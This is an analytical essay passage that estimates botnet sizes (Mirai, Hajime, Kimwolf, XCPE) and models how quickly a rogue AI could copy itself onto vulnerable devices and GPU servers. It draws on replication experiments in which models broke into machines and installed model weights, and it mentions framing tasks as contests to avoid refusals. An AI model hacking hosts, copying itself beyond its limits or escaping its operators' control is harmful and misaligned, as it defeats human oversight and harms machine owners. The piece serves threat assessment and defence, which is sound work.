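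The count also depends on whether researchers include every device ever infected or only those active at one moment. In *My Botnet Is Bigger Than Yours* (2007), Abu Rajab, Zarfoss and colleagues call these the footprint and the live population. They tracked 472 botnet channels over 300 days and found footprints of more than 450,000 when they counted the names that bots used, and around 100,000 when they counted addresses. Live populations were usually a few thousand. The live population limits how many devices an attacker can use at once, while the footprint is a better guide to how many were vulnerable at some point.

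Böck and colleagues compared several methods on the same records of Mirai and Hajime from early 2018. The table covers only a few dozen provider networks, for which they knew how long customers kept their IP addresses.

| Botnet and period | Most addresses active at once | Estimate corrected for address changes | All addresses seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hajime, one day (average) | 2,974 | 4,108 | 4,592 |
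| Hajime, 28 days | 3,169 | 7,269 | 33,496 |
| Mirai, one day (average) | 1,700 | 2,980 | 3,387 |
| Mirai, 28 days | 2,335 | 8,654 | 37,389 |

The three methods' estimates differ by at most a factor of two over a day, but over four weeks the highest figure for Mirai is 16 times the lowest. The corrected estimate is probably the best of the three, but nobody knows the true number. Böck and colleagues could check their method against known totals only on a network of measurement devices that rarely switch off.

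Companies that sell protection may also benefit from alarming totals. In *Botnet Sizes Exaggerated to Gain More Funding for Defenses*, Rashid (2011) reported this concern from a European security agency's survey.

### Mirai

Mirai began to spread on 1 August 2016. Each infected device scanned random IPv4 addresses for devices that accepted remote logins, then tried ten username and password pairs from a list of 62, many of them factory defaults. If a pair worked, the infected device reported it to a central server, and a separate program installed the malware. Unlike Code Red, Mirai therefore relied on a central server to spread.

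Antonakakis and colleagues followed the Mirai botnet for seven months using a network telescope, which monitored 4.7 million unused addresses. They could easily recognise Mirai's probes because a normally random number in each one always matched the target's address. A device making five attempts per second would have hit the telescope about every three minutes. The probes came from 55.4 million addresses in total, more than 90 times the botnet's peak size. To avoid counting the same device repeatedly, the researchers counted the addresses that were scanning at the start of each hour. They also used internet-wide scans, decoy devices, domain-name records, more than 1,000 samples of the malware and logs from its victims.

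In Mirai's first minute, 834 devices began scanning. The botnet had infected 11,000 devices after ten minutes and 64,500 after 20 hours. The paper gives an early doubling time of 75 minutes in one place and 76 in another. That is about twice the 37 minutes the paper gives for Code Red, and about three times the 23 minutes implied by Staniford and colleagues' fit for Code Red. No single doubling time fits all of Mirai's figures. At 76 minutes per doubling, Mirai would have grown from 11,000 to 64,500 devices in a little over three hours, rather than nearly 20.

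The very fast start was probably due to preparation. A single server had already scanned the internet for about two hours that morning, and its operator may have found many of the first victims then. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that the spread later slowed because the devices had slow connections, guessing passwords often failed, or the program that installed the malware could not keep up. The first version may also have been running out of devices that accepted its passwords.

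To infect a vulnerable device, the botnet had to guess its login as well as find it. If only one of the 62 logins worked on a device, ten random guesses had roughly a one-in-six chance of including it. The growth rate *K* was therefore about a sixth of the value calculated from the number of vulnerable devices and the scanning rate alone. At five attempts per second, close to what most infected devices managed, a doubling time of 76 minutes would require about 750,000 vulnerable devices. That estimate is probably too high, since a minority of faster devices would have raised the average scanning rate, but it is of the same order of magnitude as the botnet's eventual size.

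Mirai also shows how poorly exposure predicts infection. Before the outbreak, China had 22.5 per cent of the devices that accepted the kind of remote login Mirai mainly used, but in September it had only 6.5 per cent of the infections. Colombia had 1.7 per cent of those devices and 14 per cent of the infections. This is probably because different products sell in different countries, and only some of them came with passwords on Mirai's list. Ten providers' networks held 44 per cent of all infections.

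The operators used Mirai mainly to flood websites and online services with traffic. Most of the infected devices were weak, but together they could overwhelm some of the best-defended sites on the internet. On 21 September 2016, they hit the security blog Krebs on Security with 623 gigabits per second, one of the largest attacks on record at the time. A month later, attacks on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, disrupted Amazon, Netflix and Twitter. Antonakakis and colleagues counted 15,194 attacks from late September to the following February.

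### Why Mirai levelled off

During September 2016, Mirai was running on between 200,000 and 300,000 devices at a time. It existed only in a device's working memory, so restarting the device removed it. But the password stayed the same, so another infected device could soon find the restarted device and infect it again.

In the model from the earlier sections, the botnet levels off once new infections only replace those that restarts remove. At that point the infected share of vulnerable devices is

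1 − 1/*R*,

where *R* is the reproduction number. If owners restarted their devices once a day on average, a doubling time of 76 minutes would imply an *R* of about 14 and an infected share of 93 per cent. The slower average growth after the first ten minutes would imply about two thirds. In either case, restarts explain why devices kept leaving and rejoining the botnet, but the height of the plateau depended mostly on how many devices had a password that Mirai could guess.

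Mirai grew quickly in September, while its operators were adding passwords to the malware. On 26 November, a new variant began using a flaw in home routers, and the botnet peaked at about 600,000 devices by the end of the month. It then shrank to about 100,000 by late February as providers fixed their customers' routers and acted against infections on their networks.

Rival malware also competed for the same devices. When Mirai infected a device, it shut down other malicious programs and closed the login service it had entered through. After Mirai's source code became public on 30 September, other people started their own versions, and Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of control servers with no shared infrastructure. The telescope counted all Mirai versions together, so the total did not change when one version took a device from another. Only unrelated malware could have lowered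 the total by taking devices. Antonakakis and colleagues describe the restarts and the rivalry but do not measure how much either contributed to the plateau.

### Hajime

Hajime targeted many of the same devices as Mirai and also closed login services on the ones it infected. It has no central control server. Infected devices find each other through the public network BitTorrent users rely on to share files, and they pass updates among themselves. Herwig and colleagues joined that network and listed its infected devices every 16 minutes from January to May 2018. By the time of their study, Hajime had not been used to attack anyone, and some people suspected that its author wanted to protect the devices.

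For the first two months, Hajime had about 40,000 active devices at a time. About 2,000 joined and 2,000 left every 20 minutes, fast enough to replace the whole population in under seven hours. Half of all infections lasted about five hours or less. Herwig and colleagues recorded 10.5 million identifiers over four months, but this overstates the number of devices because a device got a new identifier whenever Hajime reinfected or updated it.

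Restarts could explain this turnover, but the evidence is mixed. An earlier study found that home routers restart about once a day in developing countries and once a month in richer ones. If restarts were the main cause, infections should have lasted longer in the United States than in India or Brazil, but they were generally shorter. Some devices may also have seemed to leave only because the researchers failed to connect to them.

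The Hajime botnet is an example of an attacker learning to exploit a new weakness. On 24 March 2018, its author added an exploit for routers made by MikroTik. The average number of active devices in the botnet rose from about 43,000 in the last hour of that day to 71,000 in the next hour, when most copies fetched the update, and passed 93,000 a day later. MikroTik products rose from less than 1 per cent of the infected devices in the scan records before the update to 80 per cent the day after.

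The botnet's geography changed too. Russia had about 500 infected devices before the update and nearly 6,000 about ten hours after it. In May, an exploit for another type of router added many devices in Mexico. Brazil still had about half of the identifiers. Around three quarters of the infected devices used one family of processor, which was dominant in Brazil but not in China or the United States. Which products are popular in a country can therefore determine how much a new flaw matters there.

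### TV boxes and home networks

The largest botnets of the past two years consist mainly of cheap Android TV boxes. Many of these boxes sit behind home routers, where neither a random scan nor a worm like Mirai can reach them directly. Attackers get around this by entering the home network through a device already inside it, or by infecting the box before anyone buys it.

Kimwolf used the first method. It grew out of Aisuru, a botnet that had been infecting IoT devices since August 2024, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The Chinese security laboratory XLab estimated Aisuru's size in 2025 at about 300,000 devices, while the network company Cloudflare estimated it at one to four million. Around August 2025, Aisuru's operators began targeting TV boxes.

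Kimwolf's operators infected devices through residential proxy services, which rent out home internet connections so that a customer's traffic seems to come from an ordinary household. The operators could send commands through a rented connection to other devices in the same home (Krebs on Security, 2026). Most of the devices they infected this way were unofficial TV boxes. At least 67 per cent of the compromised devices had a maintenance service that required no login, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Kimwolf Android botnet infects over 2M devices via residential proxies*.

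Synthient, a company that tracks proxy services, says in *a broken system fueling botnets* that the Kimwolf botnet has two million devices or more and took several months to grow to that size. ThaiCERT's *New “Kimwolf” Botnet Enslaves Over 1.8 Million Android TVs* reports a slightly lower count from earlier. Researchers also saw about 12 million addresses a week. That is compatible with two million devices, since six addresses per device in a week would mean that each device kept an address for about 1.4 days.

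Home networks can have a very high density of vulnerable devices. If one of a household's ten devices is a TV box with no password, the density is one in ten for an attacker inside the network, but the box adds nothing to the density for an attacker outside the router. After Synthient's warnings, dozens of proxy services blocked this route into home networks and Kimwolf split into smaller botnets, although the TV boxes were as weak as before.

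Other boxes are infected from the start. Google sued the unknown operators of BADBOX 2.0 in July 2025 and described it as a botnet of more than 10 million devices. SecurityWeek reports that many of the boxes in Kimwolf had also come with malware. Krebs on Security (2026) found signs that Kimwolf's operators might have had direct access to BADBOX 2.0.

The clearest case came to light in November 2026, when Google and several partners acted against a botnet called XCPE. Google counted more than 1.3 million infected TV boxes, a figure Synthient's founder called "highly conservative", and traced the malware to Videostrong, a Chinese manufacturer. Krebs (2026), in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*, explains that the boxes loaded the malware when their owners first switched them on, which got around Google's security tests. The same malware turned up in karaoke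 machines, digital signs and devices for remote healthcare. Google expected the operation to cut off at least another 10 million devices that Videostrong's criminal customers had infected by other routes.

These botnets make money mostly from their victims' internet connections. According to ThaiCERT, more than 96 per cent of the commands sent to Kimwolf's devices turned them into proxies, though the botnet also carried out record-breaking attacks. GreedyRat sells bandwidth from more than 100,000 TV boxes a day, according to *GreedyRat Botnet Turns Hijacked Android TV Boxes Into Cash* (The Hacker News, 2026). BADBOX had returned by late November, and *A new malware network is generating 40 billion fake ad requests* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports 40 billion fraudulent requests a day.

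### The numbers in 2026

There are good recent counts of some botnets, but much less is known about the devices that attackers have not yet compromised.

| Group | Recent figure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Connected IoT devices | about 21 billion at the end of 2025, according to the market research company IoT Analytics | An estimate that leaves out computers and phones |
| Exposed devices | No agreed total | Each scan covers only certain services and misses devices behind routers |
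| Vulnerable devices | No agreed total, but at least several million | The number depends on which weaknesses the attacker can use |
| Compromised devices | Kimwolf: at least 2 million at its height. XCPE: more than 1.3 million, plus an estimated 10 million linked devices. GreedyRat: more than 100,000 a day | The same device may be in several botnets |

Computerworld puts the number of connected devices at 8.4 billion for 2017, so the total has more than doubled since Mirai, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same products. The number of vulnerable devices may not have doubled, since newer products may have better passwords and automatic updates.

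The botnet totals cannot simply be added together either. XCPE's boxes downloaded software for several proxy services, so other counts may include the same boxes. Kimwolf alone, at two million devices, would amount to about one in 10,000 connected IoT devices, close to Code Red's density of one in 12,000 addresses. But Kimwolf had to get inside home networks to reach its devices, while Code Red could reach its victims from anywhere on the internet.

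Someone who controls malware preinstalled on a product does not have to search for vulnerable devices. Videostrong could send new software to every XCPE box that was online, and it sold that access to criminals. A rogue AI that bought or stole similar access could take over a million devices at once, without a worm's slow early growth.

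## Which devices could run an AI model?

The devices in the Mirai and Kimwolf botnets flooded websites and relayed other people's traffic, which takes little memory or processing power. Running an AI model takes a lot of both. The spread of an AI that carries its own weights therefore depends on the density of usable hosts, the vulnerable devices that can also run the model. Larger models have fewer usable hosts, but a model small enough to run on almost any device may not be capable enough to spread.

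### Memory

To run a model at a useful speed, a device has to hold the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, in working memory. The memory needed is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. Developers often publish models at two bytes per parameter, and users can round the parameters to about half a byte each with a modest loss of quality. Google's open model Gemma 4 26B-A4B has 25.2 billion parameters, according to *POCKET now speaks Gemma 4*, so it needs about 50 GB at two bytes each and 12.6 GB at half a byte.

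Running a model takes somewhat more memory than half a byte per parameter. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, ran a one-billion-parameter model on a cheap single-board computer with 4 GB of memory. At half a byte per parameter, the file would have been 500 MB, but it was 768 MB, probably because some parts of the model were stored at higher precision. Memory use peaked at about 1.3 GB. The four-billion-parameter version would have needed about 3.6 GB, but the board, which also controlled the lights at home, had only 3 GB to spare.

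### Speed and bandwidth

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the processor must read every parameter it uses from memory. The top speed for a single user is therefore roughly the memory's bandwidth divided by the amount of data read per token. Saxton's board wrote about 13 tokens per second, so it was reading about 10 GB per second. At that rate, a nine-billion-parameter model would write about two tokens per second if it fit in the board's memory.

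An agent also has to read the output of its commands. The board processed about 37 tokens of input per second, so a 10,000-token log would have taken four and a half minutes.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. Gemma 4 26B-A4B uses about four billion, so at half a byte per parameter, a computer reads about 2 GB from memory for each token. All 25.2 billion parameters still have to fit in memory, but an ordinary PC with enough memory can run the model without a graphics card because it reads so little per token. Gaming cards are much faster because they have faster memory. *Your RTX 3090 Doesn't Send Policy Change Emails* reports 119 tokens per second on an RTX 3090, a card from 2020 with 24 GB of memory, and 150 on the newer RTX 4090.

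GLM-5.2, a larger open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is too big for a single home computer. On Nvidia's developer forum, the user korpy reports in *GLM-5.2 IQ4_XS on 4× GB10* that a compressed 365 GB version ran at 6.28 tokens per second on four GB10 machines. These are small desktop computers made for AI developers, and each has 128 GB of memory. korpy estimates that the compressed model kept at least 97 per cent of its accuracy. The previous version, GLM-5.1, has 744 billion parameters and uses about 40 billion per token, according to *local llms leave the lab*.

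The companies behind the leading closed models rarely publish how many parameters those models have. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that some may have more than five trillion. Stored at half a byte each, five trillion parameters would require the memory of 32 datacentre GPUs with 80 GB apiece.

| Model | Weights at about half a byte per parameter | Data read per token | Time to copy at 20 megabits per second | Smallest suitable machine |
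|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 0.77 GB | 0.77 GB | 5 minutes | TV box or single-board computer with 4 GB |
| A 9-billion model | 4.5 GB | 4.5 GB | 30 minutes | PC with 8 to 16 GB |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 12.6 GB | 2 GB | 84 minutes | PC with 24 GB, or a gaming card |
| GLM-5.2 | 365 GB | about 20 GB, if it resembles GLM-5.1 | 41 hours | Four GB10 machines, or a server with at least five 80 GB GPUs |
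| A frontier model of 5 trillion | 2,500 GB | unknown | 12 days | Part of a datacentre |

### Capability against size

Many cameras and home routers have well under a gigabyte of memory, so they cannot hold even the smallest model in the table. A TV box can hold it, but a model that small makes too many mistakes to be much use to an attacker. Saxton asked the one-billion-parameter model to control imaginary lights. It correctly turned "about a third" into a brightness of 33, but it issued a command for a garage light that was not on its list of permitted devices. It passed six of eight checks. If a model got each step right three quarters of the time and could not recover from errors, it would finish a 20-step task about once in 315 attempts.

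However, ordinary computers are becoming able to run more capable models. The newsletter Import AI (2025) described prototype malware that used an AI model on the victim's own machine. The malware's developer thought the technique would work only on high-end workstations and on Copilot+ PCs, which are Windows machines with a built-in AI chip. Since then, Google has released Gemma 4 12B, which runs on a laptop with 16 GB of memory and no GPU. According to *Newsroom Test*, it is as capable as the 26-billion-parameter version.

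Suppose an attacker can take over 100,000 devices: 80,000 cameras and routers, 15,000 TV boxes with 4 GB of memory, 4,900 PCs with 16 GB, and 100 PCs with a 24 GB graphics card. The one-billion-parameter model could run on 20,000 of them and a nine-billion-parameter model on 5,000. Gemma 4 26B-A4B would run comfortably on only 100, and GLM-5.2 on none. If one address in 10,000 belongs to a vulnerable device, an attacker trying random addresses would need an average of ten million attempts to find one of the 100 PCs with a 24 GB graphics card.

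### Anthropic's TV boxes

An AI could get around the memory limit by dividing a model among several devices. Zhou and Freeman tried this with 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each and had 4 GB of memory. Each box ran a piece of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, and together they generated 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, a reply of 400 tokens, or about 300 words, would take 17 minutes. One RTX 3090 is about 300 times as fast as the 15 boxes together, which makes its output equal to that of about 4,600 boxes.

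A replicator also has to set up its model on devices it has never seen before. In a test, Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, installed a model on eight of nine hardware types. Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) reports that the installed model was Llama 3.1 8B, so Qwen did not copy itself. The test is still good evidence that a small model can install another of about its own size.

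When the agents left notes for later copies, their success rate at this task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as high as 84 per cent in later ones. Adding Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, as an adviser made no measurable difference.

To test the whole replication cycle, Zhou and Freeman built a network of eight cloud computers that behaved like Android devices and placed an AI worm on one of them. The worm had to find the other machines, copy itself to each one and get a model working there. When it used GLM-5.2, the worm reached all eight machines in four of five trials. The smaller open models could do individual steps but failed to complete the full sequence.

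GLM-5.2, the open model that completed the cycle, needs roughly 90 times the memory of one TV box, far too much for the cheap devices it was learning to take over. The models that might have run on a few such devices did not complete the cycle. The paper treats its results as an upper bound because the machines had a debugging service that accepted commands without a login.

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, said on X that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". According to Nolan, Kurtzer objected that the researchers' own software launched the agents, the agents had instructions to spread, and the target machines required no login. The first two points weaken the study as evidence that an AI would start to spread on its own, but they matter less if a criminal releases one on purpose. The missing login is unrealistic for most computers but not for cheap TV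 boxes, since at least two thirds of the devices in Kimwolf had the same fault.

### The forecast for small models

Based on past trends, Zhou and Freeman expect open models with 30 billion parameters or fewer to match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026. By early December, no known public test had shown a model of this size completing the whole cycle. Gemma 4 12B shows that similar ability can fit into half the space, but general ability is only a rough guide to success at a long task in which one bad command can ruin the attempt. A small model that met the forecast would also have matched GLM-5.2 only on a network without logins, and would still have to break into better-protected devices.

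Even a successful small model would be slow. Red Code reports Anthropic's estimates that preparing new devices would take 28 to 51 hours with Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours with Gemma 4 26B-A4B. At 0.39 tokens per second, a model could write about 100,000 to 210,000 tokens in 71 to 150 hours. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days, which is consistent with these estimates.

### What a million boxes would produce

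A million TV boxes would form about 66,700 groups of 15. If each group generated 0.39 tokens per second, they would generate about 26,000 tokens per second in total. About 220 RTX 3090 cards, each serving one user, could match that rate.

A datacentre GPU can write more tokens per second than a gaming card because it has faster memory and usually serves many users at once. Each time it reads a parameter, it can use it for all of their next tokens. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, reports that a network the size of Kimwolf, with over two million devices, would have about as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 datacentre chips. By that estimate, a million boxes would equal about 20 H100s, each writing 1,300 tokens per second. An H100 with enough simultaneous requests could probably run a model like Gemma 4 faster than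 that, in which case a million boxes would equal fewer than 20.

Renting 20 H100s at $3 an hour each would cost $1,440 a day. An AI with that much money, or with a stolen cloud login, could get as much computing power as it would from a million TV boxes. The boxes would be harder to switch off but also much harder to acquire.

The total of 26,000 tokens per second also overstates how useful the boxes are, because no single agent could run at that speed. Each of the AI's tens of thousands of agents would take 36 hours to write 50,000 tokens, which one RTX 3090 would write in seven minutes. Having many agents helps when the work divides into separate jobs, such as trying many targets, but much less when each step of a break-in depends on the result of the last.

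If the boxes were in different homes, they would also have to send data over the internet to produce each token. With the model divided into 15 consecutive pieces and a delay of 30 milliseconds between boxes, this would add about 0.45 seconds to the 2.6 seconds that each token already takes. That is a modest slowdown, but other ways of dividing a model need many more exchanges per token and would be slowed more.

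Losing TV boxes could be a bigger problem. Half the infections in the Hajime botnet lasted about five hours or less. If TV boxes dropped out at that rate, independently of one another, half the groups would lose a member within 20 minutes, after writing fewer than 500 tokens. The AI could keep copies of each piece of the model on spare boxes, but each group would then need more than 15 boxes. Malware that survives a restart would also make the groups last longer.

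### Exposed machines with GPUs

Zhou and Freeman call datacentre GPUs a "clear, high-value target" for an AI worm. In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 internet-exposed hosts running Ollama, a program that lets people run open models on their own machines. They collected the data over roughly ten months, so fewer hosts would have been online at any one time, and hosts that changed address may have inflated the total. Ollama also runs on laptops, so the figure is not a count of powerful GPUs.

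An AI may be able to use an open model server without breaking in, because the server may answer requests from anyone. The AI would be limited to whatever model the owner had installed. To run its own weights there, it would need control of the machine.

Attackers have already spread from one GPU cluster to another. Ray is an open-source program that divides AI work among many machines. Its developers expect owners to keep it on a private network, and by default it has accepted jobs without a login. In November 2025, the security company Oligo described ShadowRay 2.0, a campaign against Ray clusters left open to the internet. The attackers mined cryptocurrency on the clusters' GPUs and used the clusters to find and infect others.

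Oligo put the number of exposed Ray servers at more than 230,000, or about one in 18,700 IPv4 addresses. That is close to the density for Code Red, which had one vulnerable machine in 12,000 addresses. The Ray figure is an upper limit on the number of servers a rogue AI could use, since some exposed servers may be secure and others may have no GPU. ShadowRay 2.0 spread a small mining program, which is much easier to copy than a model. Still, the attackers reached the kind of hardware that could run a large model, through an open service whose risks had been public for about two years.

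### One GPU host for many weak devices

A camera that cannot run a model can still carry out commands from a model on a GPU host, much as the compromised machines did in the Toronto test. The commands need very little bandwidth. A token is about four characters of English text, so even 1,300 tokens per second come to about 5 kilobytes per second, which almost any home connection can carry. Agents spend much of their time waiting for commands to finish, and the GPU can work for other agents in the meantime. If each agent needs an average of five tokens per second, an RTX 3090 generating 119 tokens per second can support about 24 agents, and an H100 generating 1,300 can support 260.

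In the earlier example, the 15,000 TV boxes would form 1,000 groups and generate 390 tokens per second in total. The 100 gaming PCs would generate 11,900, about 30 times as many, despite being only 0.1% of the vulnerable devices. The PCs could support about 2,400 agents at a time, working through any of the 80,000 cameras and routers. Most devices on that network would be weak, but securing the 100 PCs would remove far more of the AI's computing power than securing every TV box.

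## How fast could an AI copy itself from machine to machine?

If an AI directs thousands of weak devices from a single GPU host, switching off that host ends the operation. To survive a shutdown, the AI has to copy its weights to another machine that can run them, and the new copy has to be able to do the same. Palisade Research, an American security research lab, timed this process in spring 2026. Its agents already knew which machine to attack, so its figures leave out the time an AI would spend searching for one.

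### Earlier tests

In the first replication tests, a model had to install a different, smaller model. Fudan University's *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication* compares tests by METR, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which used the small open models GPT-J and Mistral-7B as the models to be copied. The tested systems mostly failed. DeepMind reported in 2024 that its Gemini 1.0 models could not complete any of the tasks.

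In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked 32 AI systems to copy themselves. The researchers counted a success only if the new copy ran separately from the original and could do the same things. Eleven systems succeeded, some with models of only 14 billion parameters. But the systems already had access to the target machine, so they did not have to break in. The researchers had also built a harness to get the best performance from each model.

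In the same year, *RepliBench* divided replication into 86 tasks in 20 families. According to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the tasks covered abilities such as obtaining the weights, installing them on new computers and finding the money or computing power to run them. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 families. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten tries, so a model that succeeded in only 7 per cent of its tries would score above 50 per cent. The models struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running, and *RepliBench* concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat.

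### Palisade's experiment

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, combined the break-in with the copying. Most runs used a GPU server with two containers, sealed-off software environments that behave like separate machines. One held the agent and the model's files, and the other ran a web application with one planted weakness. A single prompt told the agent to break into the target, find login details and install a working copy of the model and its harness there. The prompt gave the target's name but not its weakness.

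The weaknesses were of four common types: a faulty hash check, template injection, SQL injection and broken access control. Air and colleagues tracked eight milestones. Four covered the break-in: finding the application, getting a username and password, logging in, and gaining administrator access. The other four were finding the model's files, copying them across, starting the inference software and getting a response from the new copy. A run counted as a success only if the new copy responded.

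The whole project took more than 1,000 runs, with 22 versions of the prompt. The table shows results for the first target, excluding runs where the model refused the task.

| Model | Administrator access | Working replica |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 of 37 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 35 of 36 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
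| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 9 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 25 of 31 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 30 of 47 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 of 48 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never produced a replica, while GPT-5.4 did so in 12 of 36 runs.

The Qwen models have open weights, so they could copy themselves. Claude and GPT had no access to their own weights and copied Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. The 81 per cent figure therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 can install a large model on a machine it has broken into. An escaped Opus would also have to obtain its own weights and find hardware big enough for them.

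The rise from 6 to 81 per cent in a year came entirely from models getting much better at copying themselves after breaking in. Opus 4 had already gained administrator access in every run, but usually failed to transfer the weights. Opus 4.5 usually transferred them but could not get the new copy to respond. Each application had a single easy weakness, so the successful break-ins are little evidence of how the models would do against harder targets.

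The Qwen and Claude results are harder to compare. Claude did the whole job in one session, while the Qwen agents had to hand the copying to a second agent because the full task produced more text than they could handle at once. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B lost half of its remaining runs at that handover, though a better harness might have saved some of them.

Refusals also matter, because a copy that refuses to attack makes no further copies. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 runs, often describing the task as unauthorised access. If refusals count as failures, its success rate drops from 19 to 7 per cent, and Qwen3.6-27B's drops from 33 to 27 per cent. Refusals are weak protection against a criminal, who could retrain an open model to stop refusing. Air and colleagues found that presenting the task as a hacking contest or a safety test was sometimes enough to avoid a refusal.

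### From one copy to the next

An outbreak needs copies that can make further copies. To test this in the containers, Air and colleagues saved a machine on which Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had installed itself and launched attacks from it on a second target, then did the same with a third. Excluding refusals, the model produced a working replica in 10 of 114 runs (9 per cent) at the second hop and 6 of 94 (6 per cent) at the third.

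The copies still gained administrator access in well over 90 per cent of these runs. Most failures came later, when the replication agent did not start, could not finish the transfer, or could not get the model running. If each hop had only one attempt, the chance of completing all three would be 0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06, or about one in 1,000. A real replicator could try again, so a low success rate would slow it down but not necessarily stop it.

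The best-known result comes from a different set-up, with four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B once, on the Canadian machine. It broke into the American machine, copied its weights, harness and prompt there, and started the new copy. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the copy in Finland did the same to the Indian one. Each machine had a different weakness, and nobody intervened. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, an average of about 54 minutes each.

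This was one successful chain. At the 33 per cent success rate from the container tests, three attempts in a row would all succeed about one time in 27. The chain does show that distance and borders make little difference to the copying time.

### 13,000 replicas in 12 hours

Palisade also built a public simulator of how an outbreak could grow. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the simulator uses the measured copying times and success rates, lets every copy make more copies, and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. With Opus's results, it produces 13,000 simulated replicas in 12 hours.

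That is a doubling time of about 53 minutes, close to the time for one hop in the four-country test. Another 12 hours at the same rate would produce 169 million replicas, more than 700 times the number of exposed Ray servers that Oligo counted. Palisade calls the simulation an upper limit because a real agent would have to find vulnerable machines with powerful enough GPUs, and many machines would be better defended.

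Having few vulnerable devices to begin with would slow the outbreak from the start, whereas running out of uninfected ones would slow it only near the end, as in the logistic model of earlier worms.

### Adding the search

The generation time is the time from one copy starting to work until it has made the next working copy. It consists of the time to find a usable host and the time to copy the AI there:

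generation time = *N*/(*sV*) + *c*.

Here *V* is the number of usable hosts, *N* the number of addresses, *s* the number of random attempts each copy makes per second, and *c* the copying time, including the break-in. Copying time is close to zero for a classic worm, but an AI's generation time cannot be shorter than *c*.

The figures below are illustrative, since nobody has measured an AI searching the whole internet. They assume ten attempts per second across all IPv4 addresses, somewhat faster than Code Red. The middle column uses the 54 minutes from Palisade's chain. The last uses 13 hours, the time needed to transfer the 119 gigabytes of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B at 20 megabits per second.

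| Usable hosts | Average search | Generation time if copying takes 10 minutes | 54 minutes | 13 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 7 minutes | 17 minutes | 61 minutes | 13 hours |
| 100,000 | 72 minutes | 82 minutes | 2 hours | 14 hours |
| 10,000 | 12 hours | 12 hours | 13 hours | 25 hours |
| 1,000 | 5 days | 5 days | 5 days | 5.5 days |

If copying takes 54 minutes, search takes equally long when there are about 130,000 usable hosts, or one in 32,000 addresses. When there are far more hosts than that, density hardly affects the speed. Halving the usable hosts from a million to 500,000 lengthens a generation only from 61 minutes to 68. The speed depends almost entirely on density when hosts are much scarcer, so halving them from 10,000 to 5,000 lengthens a generation from 13 hours to 25.

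Searching for usable hosts slows the simulated outbreak, especially when they are scarce. If every attempt succeeds and each copy takes only 54 minutes, one copy becomes about 8,000 in 12 hours. With search time included, the total is roughly 3,000 with a million usable hosts, 70 with 100,000, and two with 10,000.

As with ordinary worms, the number of copies doubles in less time than the average search takes. With 10,000 usable hosts, it doubles about every nine and a half hours, although the average generation takes 13 hours.

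The crossover point falls as copying takes longer. It is about 720,000 usable hosts if copying takes ten minutes and 9,000 if it takes 13 hours. It would be a few thousand for the slow replicator on cheap devices that Zhou and Freeman describe, which has a doubling time of days. Faster searching also lowers the crossover point. At Slammer's 4,000 attempts per second, the search would take longer than the 54 minutes of copying only if there were fewer than about 330 usable hosts.

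Suppose that one attempt in three succeeds, a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, and the agent looks for a new target after each failure. Search time and copying time both triple, so a generation takes about three hours with a million hosts and a day and a half with 10,000. The two times are still equal at 130,000 hosts. At a 6 per cent success rate, a generation would take 17 hours even with a million hosts. If the agent can instead keep trying the same machine until it succeeds, only the copying time triples, and searching takes longer than copying only below about 44,000 hosts.

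Scarce hardware adds a delay that the formula leaves out. An agent often cannot tell from outside whether a machine has a suitable GPU, and Palisade's agents checked only after they had logged in. If one vulnerable device in ten is usable and each break-in takes ten minutes, the agent spends an average of 90 minutes breaking into unusable devices before it reaches a usable one. If only one in 1,000 is usable, as with the gaming PCs in the earlier example, the average is about a week. Devices that cannot run the model could therefore slow this kind of spread, unless the agent can recognise them quickly or use them to help search.

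Because copies get removed, an AI can keep spreading only if usable hosts are dense enough, as with ordinary worms. If copies survive for ten days on average, each must make at least one more in that time. At ten attempts per second, this requires about 500 usable hosts. With a success rate of one in three and a new search after each failure, it requires about 1,500.

### Lists of exposed machines

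An AI could start from the records of internet-wide scans instead of searching at random, much as the agents in the print-management attacks worked from a list of targets. If one entry in 100 on its list led to a usable host, an AI making ten checks per second would find a usable host every ten seconds on average. The generation time would then be almost exactly 54 minutes, whether the internet held 10,000 usable hosts or a million.

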